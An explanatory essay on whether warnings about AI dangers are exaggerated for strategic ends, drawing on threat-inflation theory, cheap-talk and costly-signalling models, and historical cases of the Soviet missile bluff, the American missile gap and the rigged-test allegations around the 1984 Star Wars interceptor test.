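# Are AI dangers exaggerated to put pressure on rivals or to win support for a treaty?

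## What counts as exaggeration, and why warnings are hard to believe

Since at least the invention of nuclear weapons, people who warn about dangerous technologies have often been accused of exaggerating the danger for their own ends. Many public statements about artificial intelligence (AI) now draw the same accusation. Critics have accused AI developers of describing their own products as dangerous in order to look powerful or to shape regulation in their own favor, which is known as regulatory capture. They have also accused governments of overstating a rival country's progress, and campaigners of overstating the risk of catastrophe to build support for an international treaty. These accusations usually confuse the speaker's motive with the truth of the warning, since a firm can profit from a correct warning and a campaigner with nothing to gain can be wrong.

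The people who know most about a danger also tend to have a stake in what others believe about it, which makes their warnings hard to judge. A company that trains a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time) sees the test results before anyone else, and it also sells the model. An intelligence service knows more than most about a rival's weapons, and its budget depends in part on how frightening those weapons look. If a legislature ignored every witness with a stake in the outcome, it would have few informed witnesses left, but believing them all would in effect let them set its policy.

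Open debate does not reliably correct exaggerated threats. A chapter on American foreign policy from the Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation in Washington, gives an economic reason: the costs of an expansive policy are spread across the whole population, while the benefits go to a few groups, which then have reason to promote the threats that justify it. Nobody has an equally strong reason to organise on the other side. Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, describes persuasion through fear as a long bipartisan tradition in the United States, with risks as well as rewards, using China and climate change as examples.

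### Three kinds of claim, four audiences

Some claims are about the speaker's own capability, as when a government says it can build missiles at a certain rate or a company says its model can do a certain job. Such a claim is a bluff if the speaker knows it is false and makes it to change a rival's behaviour. The speaker has the best evidence and could often settle the matter with a demonstration, so a refusal to demonstrate deserves some attention, although states can also have reasons to hide their strength.

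Claims about a rival's capability rest on poorer evidence. The speaker usually has it second-hand, may have to keep the source secret, and is addressing people who cannot check it. The rival's denial helps little, because the rival would deny a true claim too. Honest mistakes are common in such claims, which makes exaggeration easier because it can pass for a mistake.

No one side controls the evidence about a danger shared by all, such as the climate after a nuclear war or an AI system that escapes human control. Much of that evidence consists of models and forecasts that any competent scientist can examine. But the claim is about the future, so current observation may not settle it. And if people heed the warning and the disaster never comes, a critic can cite its absence as proof that the warning was false.

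These claims reach at least four audiences: a rival state, the speaker's own legislature and public, possible treaty partners, and investors. Whether a speaker would like to exaggerate or understate something depends on the audience. A government may want its forces to look large to a rival, but when it asks its legislature for money, it would rather they looked small and the rival's looked large. A company wants investors to think that its product is powerful and that any danger is manageable. Since all these audiences can usually read the same speech, a statement that seems to go against the speaker's interest with one audience may help the speaker with another. Asking what a speaker gains from a claim is therefore of little use without specifying the audience.

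### Exaggeration, error and sincere alarm

Suppose a defence ministry's evidence suggests that a rival has between 20 and 40 of some weapon, most likely 30. If the minister says 30 and the true number turns out to be 5, he has made an error. If he says the army should prepare for 40 because running short would be worse than overspending, he is planning for the worst case, which is legitimate as long as he presents 40 as the top of the range. If he says flatly that the rival has 40, he exaggerates. He also exaggerates if he says 60, even if inspectors later count 60.

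A claim is exaggerated, in this sense, if it is stronger than the speaker's own evidence supported at the time. Later discoveries do not change whether it was exaggerated. So people can exaggerate a real danger, and someone who gave a false warning may still have been honest.

Threat inflation is a related idea with a different standard. Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define it as an attempt by elites to create concern about a threat beyond the scope and urgency that "a disinterested analysis would justify". The standard is the judgment of an analyst with no stake in the answer, so a speaker who believes every word can still inflate a threat. They offer this definition as a baseline and concede that several contributors to their volume find it imperfect.

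Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, tried to make the concept easier to apply. He gives four marks, any one of which separates threat inflation from what he calls "ordinary conservatism":

- The claims go beyond the range that disinterested experts would find plausible.
- The speaker consistently asserts the worst case on factual questions that have little to do with one another.
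- The speaker holds evidence for the worst case to a lower standard than evidence against it.
- The reasoning is circular.

Kaufmann's case is the George W. Bush administration's campaign for the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which in his judgement shows all four. The reasoning was circular because officials cited Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and cited the weapons as evidence of his intentions. An American intelligence estimate of October 2002 had concluded that he was unlikely to start an unprovoked attack with such weapons, but officials went on describing him as a man no threat of retaliation would deter. He argues that senior officials had settled on a policy and picked the assessments that helped it, and does not blame mistakes by the intelligence agencies. One unnamed official told a reporter that the administration had not lied and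 that it was "just a matter of emphasis". This is a common form of exaggeration, in which a speaker can defend each sentence separately but together they claim more than the evidence supports.

The pattern of worst-case claims is probably the most useful of the four marks to an outsider. If honest errors were as likely to fall on one side as the other, a speaker would err upward on four unrelated questions only one time in sixteen. There is an innocent explanation, though, and the school of international relations known as realism supplies it. Thrall and Cramer set out the argument: governments cannot see into each other's intentions, the penalty for underestimating an enemy may be ruin, and so responsible leaders attend to the worst case on every question at once, above all after a surprise attack. What looks like inflation afterwards was, on this view, a disagreement about how much weight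 the worst case deserved. The political scientist Ronald Krebs, whom they cite here, disputed Kaufmann's account directly in an exchange of letters, Krebs and Kaufmann (2005), in *Selling the Market Short?*

The realist argument seriously weakens any test that depends on what disinterested experts would have found plausible at the time, because experts often disagreed and hindsight makes it seem too obvious who was right. It does much less to excuse circular reasoning, or the suppression of contrary evidence, which Kaufmann also alleges. A minister can plan for the worst without hiding estimates that the danger is smaller.

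Sincere alarm is the hardest case to classify. Psychologists distinguish plain errors of reasoning from motivated biases, in which people protect their self-regard or justify decisions they have already made. Such biases help to explain how leaders who appear self-serving can honestly believe that they act for the nation, as Thrall and Cramer report. Thrall and Cramer also describe a second bias that matters in any arms race. People tend to attribute a rival's conduct to character and their own to circumstances, so they see the rival's arms purchases as aggressive and their own as defensive. Two governments could therefore each inflate the threat from the other without lying. However, sincere belief does not make thin evidence stronger. A speaker who is sure of a danger can say so and give the grounds, and exaggerates only by presenting that belief as a finding.

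Securitisation theory studies how a speaker persuades an audience to treat an issue as a threat to survival, and so to accept measures outside normal politics. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) apply the theory to 25 American texts on AI. They stress that a speaker's success shows that the portrayal was persuasive, not that the danger is real.

### How much a warning can convey when talk is free

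Economists call a statement "cheap talk" if the speaker can make it without expense or penalty, whether it is true or false. Cheap talk can still be worth hearing. Dean's (2017) lecture slides, *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a bomb disposal squad, whose members all want the same thing and so have every reason to believe one another. Cheap talk is harder to believe when the speaker wants the listener to do somewhat more or less than the listener would choose with full knowledge. The standard treatment of that situation is Crawford and Sobel's (1982) *Strategic Information Transmission*.

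In a simple example of their model, the danger is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. Only the speaker sees this number. The listener chooses a response, also a number, and wants it to equal the danger, while the speaker wants it to be 0.05 higher than the danger. Each loses the square of the distance between the actual response and the one they wanted, so a miss of 0.2 is four times as bad as a miss of 0.1. Both know these rules, including the gap of 0.05.

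Exact figures are useless here. If the listener believed them, a speaker whose true figure was 0.40 would report 0.45 to get the response she wanted. The listener would expect this and subtract 0.05. She would then add 0.10, he would subtract 0.10, and so on, so no reported number would have a stable meaning.

A listener can still believe reports that use only rough categories, because exaggerating would mean moving up a whole category. The speaker may then have to choose between a response slightly lower than she wants and one much higher. For the reports to stay believable, a speaker who sees a danger exactly on the boundary between two categories must find both responses equally unattractive. The listener responds to each category as if the danger were at its midpoint. If the lower category has width L and the upper has width U, the two responses lie L/2 below the boundary and U/2 above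 it, while the speaker's preferred response lies 0.05 above it. The two responses are equally far from her preferred one when L/2 + 0.05 = U/2 − 0.05, so U = L + 0.2. Each category must therefore be wider than the one below it by four times the gap between the responses the speaker and listener prefer.

Three categories fit into the scale on those terms:

| Warning | Danger lies between | Width | Listener's response |
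|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0 and 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.07 |
| Middle | 0.13 and 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| High | 0.47 and 1 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

A fourth category does not fit. Even if the lowest category had no width, the others would need widths of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which add up to more than 1. Dean derives the general rule for the opposite case, in which the listener wants the higher response. Kono and Kandori (2021), in their *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found mistakes in the original proof that such categories exist and supplied a correct one, so the result still holds.

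A speaker known to lean towards alarm is most informative when she says that there is little to fear. Her low warning places the danger within about an eighth of the scale. Her highest warning is the least precise, placing it anywhere from just under the middle of the scale to the top.

Talk quickly becomes less informative as interests diverge. With a gap of 0.1, only two categories remain, and the upper one covers everything above 0.3. Once the gap reaches 0.25, talk conveys no information, however much the speaker knows. The second category would then have to be wider than the first by the whole length of the scale, which leaves no room for a first category.

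The listener in this model knows the speaker's lean and allows for it, so his responses are right on average (0.5, the same as the danger). But he loses information. In the three-category case his average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 if he heard nothing and zero if the speaker could only tell the truth. The speaker's average loss is about 0.018, and a binding promise of honesty would have cut it to 0.0025, so she too would be better off if she could give up the power to exaggerate. Three categories are the best she can hope for. Dean notes that another outcome, called babbling, is always possible, in which the listener ignores every message and the speaker, knowing this, has no reason to choose her words with care.

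All of this assumes that the listener knows which way the speaker leans and by how much, but people disagree about that in public arguments about AI. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) summarises a model by John Morgan and Phillip Stocken in which the listener is unsure of the speaker's bias. In this model, a speaker whose interests match the listener's can reveal the exact danger only when it is low enough. This is probably because an alarmist would not want to send a reassuring report, so the listener can trust one, while a grave report might come from either kind of speaker. The listener therefore has to discount grave reports, and responds too weakly to the honest speaker and too strongly to the alarmist. If he has also misjudged how common alarmists are, his responses will be wrong on average too.

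Not all listeners are so careful. Blume and colleagues also describe work on audiences that include credulous people, where deception and inflated language become important. With such an audience, speakers overstate, experienced listeners discount what they say, and credulous listeners take it literally. A legislature or a newspaper's readership probably contains both kinds of listener. The simple model also assumes that the speaker knows exactly how great the danger is, which nobody who warns about future AI systems does.

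### Signals that cost something

Because words alone convey so little between parties with different interests, a speaker who wants to be believed has to send a costly signal, an act whose consequences would deter anyone who did not believe, or mean, what it conveys. *Signaling Games* (Sobel 2007) contrasts a doctor's framed diploma, a celebrity's endorsement of a cosmetic and a telephone message from an old friend. A doctor who forged the diploma would face large penalties. The endorsement costs the manufacturer money and may hurt the celebrity's reputation, but the celebrity was probably paid and may never use the product. The friend can leave the message with almost no effort or expense, and nothing forces it to be true.

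A signal that requires a sacrifice is convincing only if the sacrifice is greater for the people it is meant to exclude. In the economist Michael Spence's classic example, employers can infer ability from a degree because able students find it easier to earn. If it were equally hard for everyone, then everyone or no one would get it, and employers would learn nothing from it. A company that withholds a product as too dangerous is convincing if the product would have sold well, but much less so if it was unprofitable or if the publicity is worth more than the sales. Signaling is wasteful even when it works. Sobel shows that in the standard model every sender except the lowest type does worse than if the listener already knew the truth, so honest speakers are worse off because dishonest ones exist.

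The usual division of costly signals in international politics comes from *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997). Leaders can sink costs by doing something expensive now, such as mobilising troops. Or they can tie their hands by making a public commitment that takes little to make but exposes them to punishment, typically from voters at home, if they later back down. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind. Fearon was writing about threats and promises between states, but the distinction also applies to warnings. A developer that delays a profitable release sinks costs, because it gives up revenue now. One that publicly promises to stop training at a stated level of danger ties its hands, provided that somebody is able and willing to punish it for carrying on.

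Real signals tend to combine sunk costs and tied hands. Mobilising an army, for example, uses up money and makes retreat embarrassing. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two further kinds of cost: those that fall due in instalments, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, and those paid now that the signaller can recover by following through. He tested all four in experiments. For sunk costs, tied hands and instalments, only a high cost made a signal more credible, and a low cost had no more effect than none. Recoverable costs helped even when they were low. If the finding holds outside the laboratory, most small gestures of seriousness will not persuade a sceptical audience.

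A costly signal also cannot show that a warning is true. It can show that a speaker believes the warning or means to act on it, but people have made great sacrifices for mistaken beliefs. Evidence that a speaker can withhold but cannot forge is more useful because it bears on the danger itself. Economists model such evidence separately from cheap talk, as Navin Kartik explains in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In AI, the nearest equivalent is testing by a body that did not build the model, such as the UK government's AI Security Institute or the research organisation METR. Even then, the developer often decides which model the testers see and for how long.

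## The Soviet missile bluff and the American missile gap, 1955–1961

Between 1955 and 1961 the Soviet government made its long-range bombers and missiles look far more numerous than they were. In the United States, the Air Force and several leading politicians favoured the highest estimates of those forces, and the two exaggerations reinforced each other. Americans called the supposed Soviet lead the "bomber gap" and then the "missile gap", names that still come up when people talk of an "AI gap" with China. Outsiders could check very little until August 1960, when the first usable American satellite photographs came back. Historians can now compare the CIA's secret forecasts with its later count of what the Soviet Union had, because the agency has declassified both.

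### What Khrushchev claimed and what he had

At a Moscow air display in 1955, ten M-4 Bison jet bombers, probably all that existed, flew past the reviewing stand, then circled back and passed it again in different formations. Western observers thought they had seen at least 20. According to the CIA's *The Riddle Inside the Enigma*, a history printed alongside declassified estimates, analysts then assumed that 20 in the air meant up to 40 in service, because some aircraft would be under repair or otherwise on the ground.

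Analysts went on overstating Soviet bomber production until the end of 1957, when better methods and photographs from the U-2 spy plane led them to lower their estimates. By April 1958 they estimated that the Soviets had built about 85 Bison bombers in total, and believed that production had virtually stopped.

The missile claims had a firmer basis. In August 1957 the Soviet news agency announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket able to reach the United States from Soviet soil, and by early November two Sputnik satellites were in orbit. The test and the satellites were real, and anyone with a suitable radio could confirm that a Sputnik was overhead. But they showed only that Soviet engineers could build a powerful rocket, not how many the armed forces had. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, bluffed about the number. In February 1959 he said that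 his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs, and in November he said that one factory had produced more than 250 in a year.

At that point the Soviet Union had no ICBM on duty. Greg Thielmann writes in the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* that the first entered service in January 1960 and that only two were in place by the end of that year. The CIA later counted slightly more, with four launchers in both mid-1960 and mid-1961. The missile, which Western analysts called the SS-6, was twice the size of its American contemporaries, and its super-cooled fuel could not stay on board for long. It worked well as a space rocket but was very awkward to use as a weapon. Soviet leaders seem to have decided in about 1958 to deploy only a handful and press on with smaller successors.

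Khrushchev made several of these claims during his first campaign over Berlin, after giving the Western powers six months to accept a German peace treaty on Soviet terms. He presumably hoped fear of the missiles would weaken their resistance, although he said he was not making a threat. Oleg Penkovsky, a colonel in Soviet military intelligence who spied for the CIA and the British, told his handlers in 1961 that it was all a bluff, meant to make Western governments plan as though the Soviet Union already had enormous forces. Thielmann quotes Khrushchev giving his son much the same explanation, that the number of missiles was not so important as long as "Americans believed in our power".

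*Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history (Parkinson and Potter 1975), reports that in June 1959 two of the agency's leading missile analysts accepted Soviet mass production of missiles as a fact. In January 1960 other CIA analysts reviewed what Khrushchev had said about war since 1957 and found an increasingly confident view of the Soviet position (CIA 1960). They were trying to infer his real assumptions from speeches he had written partly to mislead them.

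American analysts had little else to go on. In March 1957 they reported no direct evidence that the Soviet Union was developing an ICBM, and five months later it tested one. In the introduction to a collection of declassified documents, the Smithsonian curator David (2020) lists that test among a series of Soviet breakthroughs that American intelligence missed. People are probably easier to convince that a rival is stronger than it looks when they have just underestimated it.

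### How the American estimates diverged

The official American forecasts appeared in National Intelligence Estimates, which the CIA drew up with the State Department and the intelligence branches of the armed services. Any of these agencies could record a dissent in a footnote. In December 1957, two months after the first Sputnik, the agencies judged that the Soviet programme had an extremely high priority and might be on a "crash" basis. They thought the Soviet Union could have its first ten ICBMs by mid-1959 at the latest and 500 within another two or three years. When they revised the dates in 1958, they added a note that the figures of 100 and 500 missiles were arbitrary. The figures illustrated what Soviet industry could produce, not what Soviet leaders were expected to order.

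That distinction was hard to preserve in public. As Thielmann points out, Americans were comparing the missiles the Soviet Union might be able to deploy with those the United States actually planned to deploy. Almost any country would seem to be behind in such a comparison.

The rate of testing gave the first serious reason for doubt. In November 1958 a panel of outside experts under Laurence Hyland of Hughes Aircraft had expected 20 to 30 more Soviet ICBM tests by the following July. When the panel met again in August 1959, there had been only 15. A country rushing a missile into service would have tested it more often, so the panel concluded that the pace was "deliberate". The next estimate of Soviet forces, completed in February 1960, therefore dropped the idea of a crash programme. It was also the first to forecast launchers as well as missiles, and officials presented it as a judgement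 of what the Soviet Union was likely to do.

Congress received the correction badly. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, said that there was no gap, a year after his predecessor, Neil McElroy, had testified that the Soviet Union could soon have a three-to-one lead in missiles. Senator Lyndon Johnson, a Democrat who chaired the joint hearing on the subject, asked why the administration had changed how it measured the threat. Allen Dulles, the director of the CIA, replied that the lower estimate came from new evidence as well as a new way of counting, but the committee remained sceptical. Its suspicion was understandable, since the administration was under attack for neglecting defence and was now reporting a smaller threat. Even so, the new forecast for mid-1961 was still at least 35 times too high.

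Dulles left the hearing angry and ordered a fresh search of the evidence. The Air Force had a long, closely held list of suspected launch sites, which it gave to the interagency committee only after the committee's chairman, an Air Force colonel, formally demanded it. A working group examined about 95 locations. It confirmed only the test range and rated four others as possible. CIA analysts also estimated from American experience that a force of 500 missiles might require as many as 500,000 construction workers and many factories. Such an effort should have left traces, but no one had found any.

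The Air Force and the Army drew opposite conclusions from the failure to find any missile sites. The Air Force held that U-2 flights had covered too little of the Soviet Union and that the sites were in places nobody had photographed. The head of Army intelligence regarded the failure itself as evidence. In the August 1960 estimate, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published as *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965*, he warned that dismissing this evidence led to "unrealistic over-estimation".

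Most of the participants accepted that the Soviet Union had only about ten ICBMs at the time, but they disagreed about how fast the number would grow. The table compares their forecasts with the CIA's later count. Its figures come from Parkinson and Potter, the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961) and the final estimate, which the Office of the Historian published as *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The September 1961 figures in the first two columns are for launchers that analysts thought existed when they wrote that estimate.

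| Date of estimate | CIA or majority, for mid-1961 | Army and Navy, for mid-1961 | Air Force, for mid-1961 | CIA or majority, for mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1960 | 140–200 | about 140 | 185 | 350–450 |
| August 1960 | 150 | 50 | 200 | 400 |
| June 1961 | 50–100 | "a few" | at least 120 | 150–300 |
| September 1961 | 10–25 | 10–25 | about 50 | 75–125 |
| Later count | 4 | 4 | 4 | 91 |

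From August 1960, the services' forecasts matched their budget interests. The Air Force flew the American bombers and was building the American ICBMs, so a large Soviet missile force was an argument for more of both. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and the Navy had its own missile to pay for, the submarine-launched Polaris. A Soviet force too small to destroy the bomber bases weakened the Air Force's case. Parkinson and Potter observe that the 36 dissenting footnotes in the August 1960 estimate served the short-term interests of the services that wrote them.

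This applies to the Army and Navy as much as to the Air Force. Their August forecast of 50 was the closest to the truth, though it was still more than ten times too high. Someone who rejected every forecast that suited its author's budget would therefore have rejected the best one available.

### The high figures in politics

The public first heard of the danger through the Gaither report, a secret review that President Eisenhower had commissioned to get a second opinion on early warning and on protecting civilians from attack. The committee finished it in November 1957, a month after Sputnik, and its contents were soon being discussed publicly. One newspaper ran a headline calling an "enormous arms outlay" vital to survival. Thielmann judges that Eisenhower and his defence secretaries understood the nuclear balance better than most of the critics who repeated such warnings. But their reassurances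 rested partly on evidence from secret U-2 flights.

Air Force generals argued their side in public. Thomas Power, who commanded the bomber force, said that the Soviet Union could destroy the American capacity to retaliate. Influential senators, including Stuart Symington, Henry Jackson, Johnson and John F. Kennedy, often supported him and his colleagues. Kennedy made the missile gap a theme of his 1960 presidential campaign. In a television interview that October, which Thielmann quotes, he predicted that the Soviet Union would lead in "those very decisive weapons of war" in the early 1960s.

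Day, in *Of myths and missiles*, calls it a myth that Kennedy learned the truth only after he took office. Kennedy had heard administration officials in open and closed hearings, and a paper that Thielmann cites concludes that he chose to believe the Air Force instead. Still, a Soviet lead was reasonable to fear even on the CIA's lower forecast of 150 Soviet launchers by mid-1961, at a time when the United States had 18 operational Atlas missiles. Kennedy exaggerated by presenting a disputed forecast as settled, when Army and Navy intelligence thought the programme much smaller and nobody had found an operational site.

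### How photographs settled the numbers

The U-2 might have settled the question of the missile gap sooner. On 1 May 1960 Soviet forces shot down the pilot Francis Gary Powers on his way to photograph sites including Plesetsk, in northern Russia, the only operational Soviet ICBM base. The United States stopped its flights over Soviet territory, and for a few months analysts had no prospect of new pictures.

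Satellites took over from the U-2 that August, when the CIA's Corona programme succeeded after a long series of failures. On about 17 August it launched a capsule with a camera and 20 pounds of film, which gave analysts their first usable satellite photographs of the Soviet Union. The pictures were less sharp than the U-2's but covered far more ground. A mission in December brought back the first view of an ICBM site.

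Analysts studied the installations at the test range and found that launch sites in the field closely resembled them. They could then search the photographs for the same layout, and in June and July 1961 they identified two ICBM complexes. By September they judged that they had good coverage of more than half of the territory where the Soviet Union was likely to base such missiles. Many of the places previously suspected of having ICBMs had none.

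Analysts believed that the Soviet Union was building its launchers in complexes of eight, so a force of 200 would have needed 25 complexes. If half of those lay in the photographed area, about a dozen should have shown up. The analysts had identified five confirmed or possible complexes in all, some still under construction. The Air Force's argument that the missiles were somewhere out of sight had been hard to refute in 1960, but it could now be true only if the Soviet Union had hidden nearly all of them in the half that the cameras had missed.

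Two other pieces of intelligence helped to explain why there was so little to photograph, and Parkinson and Potter count both as breakthroughs alongside the satellites. Penkovsky had told his handlers in the spring that the missile force barely existed, though he warned that this would change in two or three years. Analysts had also pieced together from flight movements and informants that a new type of missile had exploded at the test range in October 1960, killing or injuring hundreds of people. The Soviet Union had evidently moved on to a second generation of missiles.

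On 21 September 1961 the US intelligence agencies cut their estimate of current Soviet strength to between 10 and 25 missile launchers. The Air Force dissented, putting the number at about 50. For mid-1963 the agencies forecast 75 to 125 launchers and the Air Force forecast 250. The actual number was 91. Four days after the estimate was issued, the columnist Joseph Alsop, who had done much to spread the idea of a missile gap, published its main finding.

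The same estimate put the number of Soviet launchers for medium-range missiles at some 250 to 300, most of them aimed at Europe. Earlier estimates of these launchers had been about right. Khrushchev could therefore have threatened Paris or London with weapons he really had.

### Whether the bluff paid

The missile claims won Khrushchev no lasting concession over Berlin. The NATO countries stayed united against his 1959 deadline, and he let it pass. *Strategic Power and Soviet Foreign Policy* (Horelick and Rush, 1965) has as one of its main subjects the difference between what Soviet leaders threatened and what they could have done. A later CIA study lists deceptive claims about missile strength among several Soviet schemes that had failed by the time of the Cuban missile crisis. It treats the secret deployment of missiles in Cuba as another attempt to avoid a crash ICBM programme.

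The West could believe Khrushchev's claims without giving way to him. In 1958 American analysts thought the Soviet Union could field hundreds of ICBMs within a few years, but they also thought it almost certain that Soviet leaders knew an attack would bring unacceptable damage in return. A threat to start a war that would ruin both sides was not very credible, however many missiles Khrushchev was supposed to have. He may have made less visible gains, such as prestige or greater American caution, but none of this evidence measures them.

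It is also hard to say how much of the American build-up he caused. The inflated figures did reach decision-makers. John D. Gresham, writing for the Warfare History Network, reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, wanted to match the new American missile force to the Soviet one and had to rely on projections from Power's command. Gresham connects Power with a figure of 10,000 Minuteman missiles, ten times the number the United States eventually built.

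But the United States cannot have built up its missile force only because it believed it was behind. The administration began to back away from the missile gap in February 1961, within weeks of taking office. By September it knew that the Soviet Union would have no more than about 125 launchers in 1963, yet the United States went on to build about 1,000 Minutemen. High spending also began before Sputnik. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter dated the peak of American strategic budgets to 1956–1961, in a 1974 essay that was mainly an attack on the idea that the United States always overestimated its rival. The bomber scare may have contributed to that peak, and the missile scare probably helped to sustain it.

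Khrushchev's successors had to respond to the American build-up, however much of it he had provoked. According to the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development*, American forecasts in the 1960s underestimated how much they would sacrifice to match the American missiles, and the cost of the wider Soviet military expansion helped to destroy the country's economy.

### Mistaken or dishonest?

Historians disagree about the American estimates. In *What was the Missile Gap?*, the CIA calls them "reasonable, although erroneous". Parkinson and Potter, also writing for the agency, attribute the central mistake to the fact that nobody in Washington knew Soviet leaders had decided to deploy so few SS-6s. The missile worked well and tests continued, so analysts expected it to be deployed in large numbers. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*, referring to Kennedy's campaign, calls the gap "a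 bald fiction". Thielmann takes a middle position, finding it difficult to reach firm conclusions about motives but noting that the Air Force gained institutionally from high estimates and the Democrats gained politically from using them.

The CIA has an obvious interest in concluding that its mistakes were honest, but its estimates fell as evidence came in, which is what one would expect of honest mistakes. A memorandum published by the Office of the Historian shows that in mid-1961, before the formal revision, officials were already writing that 50 to 100 launchers was probably too high.

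The Air Force is harder to judge. One of Kaufmann's marks of threat inflation is a speaker who takes the worst case on several unrelated questions. In August 1960 the Air Force's intelligence chief dissented, each time seeing a greater threat, on the number of ICBMs, Soviet aims, future bomber strength and the number of launchers for shorter-range missiles. But these questions were partly related. He believed that Soviet leaders wanted decisive military superiority, and someone who sincerely believed that would expect them to build more of every weapon. The strongest evidence against his service is that it kept the list of suspected sites from colleagues who could have tested it, which sincerity does not excuse. The Air Force most likely inflated the threat while believing most of what it said.

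Wohlstetter objected that critics had drawn too much from the episode. He argued that the United States had underestimated how many missiles and bombers the Soviet Union would deploy, and had done so for far longer than the three years or so of the expected missile gap. The CIA's later account of the 1960s partly supports him. The forecasts of 1960 were still wrong, but these underestimates are evidence against the view that intelligence agencies always overestimate threats because it suits them.

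Complaints of this kind led the CIA in 1976 to invite a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, to reassess the evidence on Soviet strategic forces. The panel accused the agency's analysts of playing down Soviet ambitions. Opponents of arms control used its conclusions to campaign against the SALT II treaty, which would have limited both sides' missiles and bombers. War on the Rocks describes Team B and the Committee on the Present Danger, a pressure group of the time, as promoters of a myth.

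The Soviet build-up was real this time. Podvig's *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008) records that the Soviet Union was adding about 500 ICBM warheads a year in the mid-1970s, when the American total was about 2,200, and that some intelligence projections reached 14,000 by the mid-1980s. The fear was that there would be a period when a Soviet first strike could destroy the American land-based missiles, but Podvig concludes that no such window opened. Thielmann similarly finds that, in the later Cold War scares generally, Americans often learned long afterwards that Moscow had been struggling just to catch up.

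## The 1984 missile defence test and the Star Wars deception plan

In 1983 the US Army prepared a bluff about its own strength, as Khrushchev had done, this time about a weapon for shooting down missiles. On 23 March that year President Ronald Reagan had announced on television a research programme to defend the United States against Soviet nuclear missiles, which he hoped to make "impotent and obsolete". The government established the programme in January 1984 as the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and sceptics called it Star Wars. Usborne (1993), in *Reagan's great lie in the sky*, traces much of Reagan's enthusiasm to the physicist Edward Teller, who promised X-ray and particle-beam weapons in space, none of which worked. The United States had spent more than $30 billion on the programme by the time the Clinton administration declared it over in May 1993.

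### Four tests and a plan to fake a hit

The disputed test belonged to an older Army project, the Homing Overlay Experiment. Earlier interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they could not get close enough to hit their targets, according to The Eagle's *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article by Army historians. From 1976 the Army planned an interceptor that would destroy a warhead by colliding with it. Spencer, Walter and colleagues' *Ballistic Missile Defense*, the report of a later inquiry, says the aim was to show that an interceptor could find a target with an infrared (heat) sensor, track it and steer itself into the target's path.

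The Army ran four tests in 1983 and 1984. Each time it launched a mock Soviet warhead from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California and an interceptor from Kwajalein in the Marshall Islands. The interceptor carried a 13-foot net to widen its reach. The first three attempts failed, though The Eagle describes them as "not completely successful". On 10 June 1984 the fourth interceptor hit its target about 100 miles above the Pacific, at a closing speed of roughly 15,000 miles per hour. The Pentagon boasted that it had hit "a bullet with a bullet".

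For the first two tests, both in 1983, the Army had a secret contingency plan. If the interceptor passed close to the target and missed, equipment on board would make the near miss look like a hit. The inquiry later checked whether an explosive charge had destroyed the fourth target, so the equipment probably included a charge to blow up the target as the interceptor flew by. The plan was meant to make the Soviet Union think American missile defence was more advanced than it was, and so to influence arms control talks.

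The plan did not affect the outcome of the first two tests, presumably because neither interceptor came close enough for an explosion to be convincing. The Defense Department dropped it before the third test, although some of the hardware stayed on the target. A faked demonstration could have misled even an observer who distrusted everything American officials said.

### The allegation of 1993 and the inquiry of 1994

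In August 1993 the New York Times published a more serious charge from four unnamed former Reagan administration officials, that the successful fourth test was itself a fraud. The Christian Science Monitor's *Hasty Judgment on Star Wars Test* quotes the central claim, that the target carried a radio beacon and the interceptor a receiver, so that one was in effect "talking to" the other. If so, the interceptor had not found the target by its heat, which the experiment was meant to prove it could do.

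"We rigged the test," one Pentagon scientist told the newspaper. He said the managers feared losing hundreds of millions of dollars from Congress after three failures. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, the sources also said Caspar Weinberger, defence secretary from 1981 to 1987, had approved the deception programme.

Weinberger called the idea of a deception programme "quite absurd". He said that the Soviets knew about most of the American work and could read most of the American data as well as Americans could read Soviet data. If he was right, it might have been hard to fool them with a faked hit. The civilian test director, William Inglis, confirmed that the missiles carried beacons but said they were there only to let ground controllers track the missiles safely. Army officials denied rigging the test, but Aviation Week (1993) reported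 that they admitted people could have misinterpreted some of what they did.

Many critics of SDI thought it was already proved that the test had been rigged. John Pike of the Federation of American Scientists said the only debate was over how the fakery was done. In November, before any inquiry had reported, *SDI* (1993), an article in Arms Control Today, treated the rigging as an established fact.

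The General Accounting Office (GAO), which conducts investigations for Congress, examined the records of the experiment and the analyses of the test data for a Senate subcommittee. GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) gives these answers:

| Question | Finding |
|---|---|
| Was there a plan to deceive the Soviet Union? | Yes, for the first two tests |
| Did the fourth interceptor hit its target? | Yes, and the collision destroyed the target, with no explosive charge |
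| Did a beacon guide it? | No; its own infrared sensor guided its final manoeuvres |
| Had anyone made the target easier to find? | Yes; the Defense Department had increased its infrared visibility |
| Did officials misrepresent the test's performance? | No, but they told Congress about neither the deception plan nor the brighter target |

The four officials were therefore right that the Pentagon had planned a deception, which Weinberger had denied, but the records contradicted their account of the fourth test. They may have applied a true story about the earlier tests to the fourth. Even after the inquiry, a reader could easily have missed the distinction, because European Stars and Stripes used the headline *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994) for an article reporting that the fourth test was genuine.

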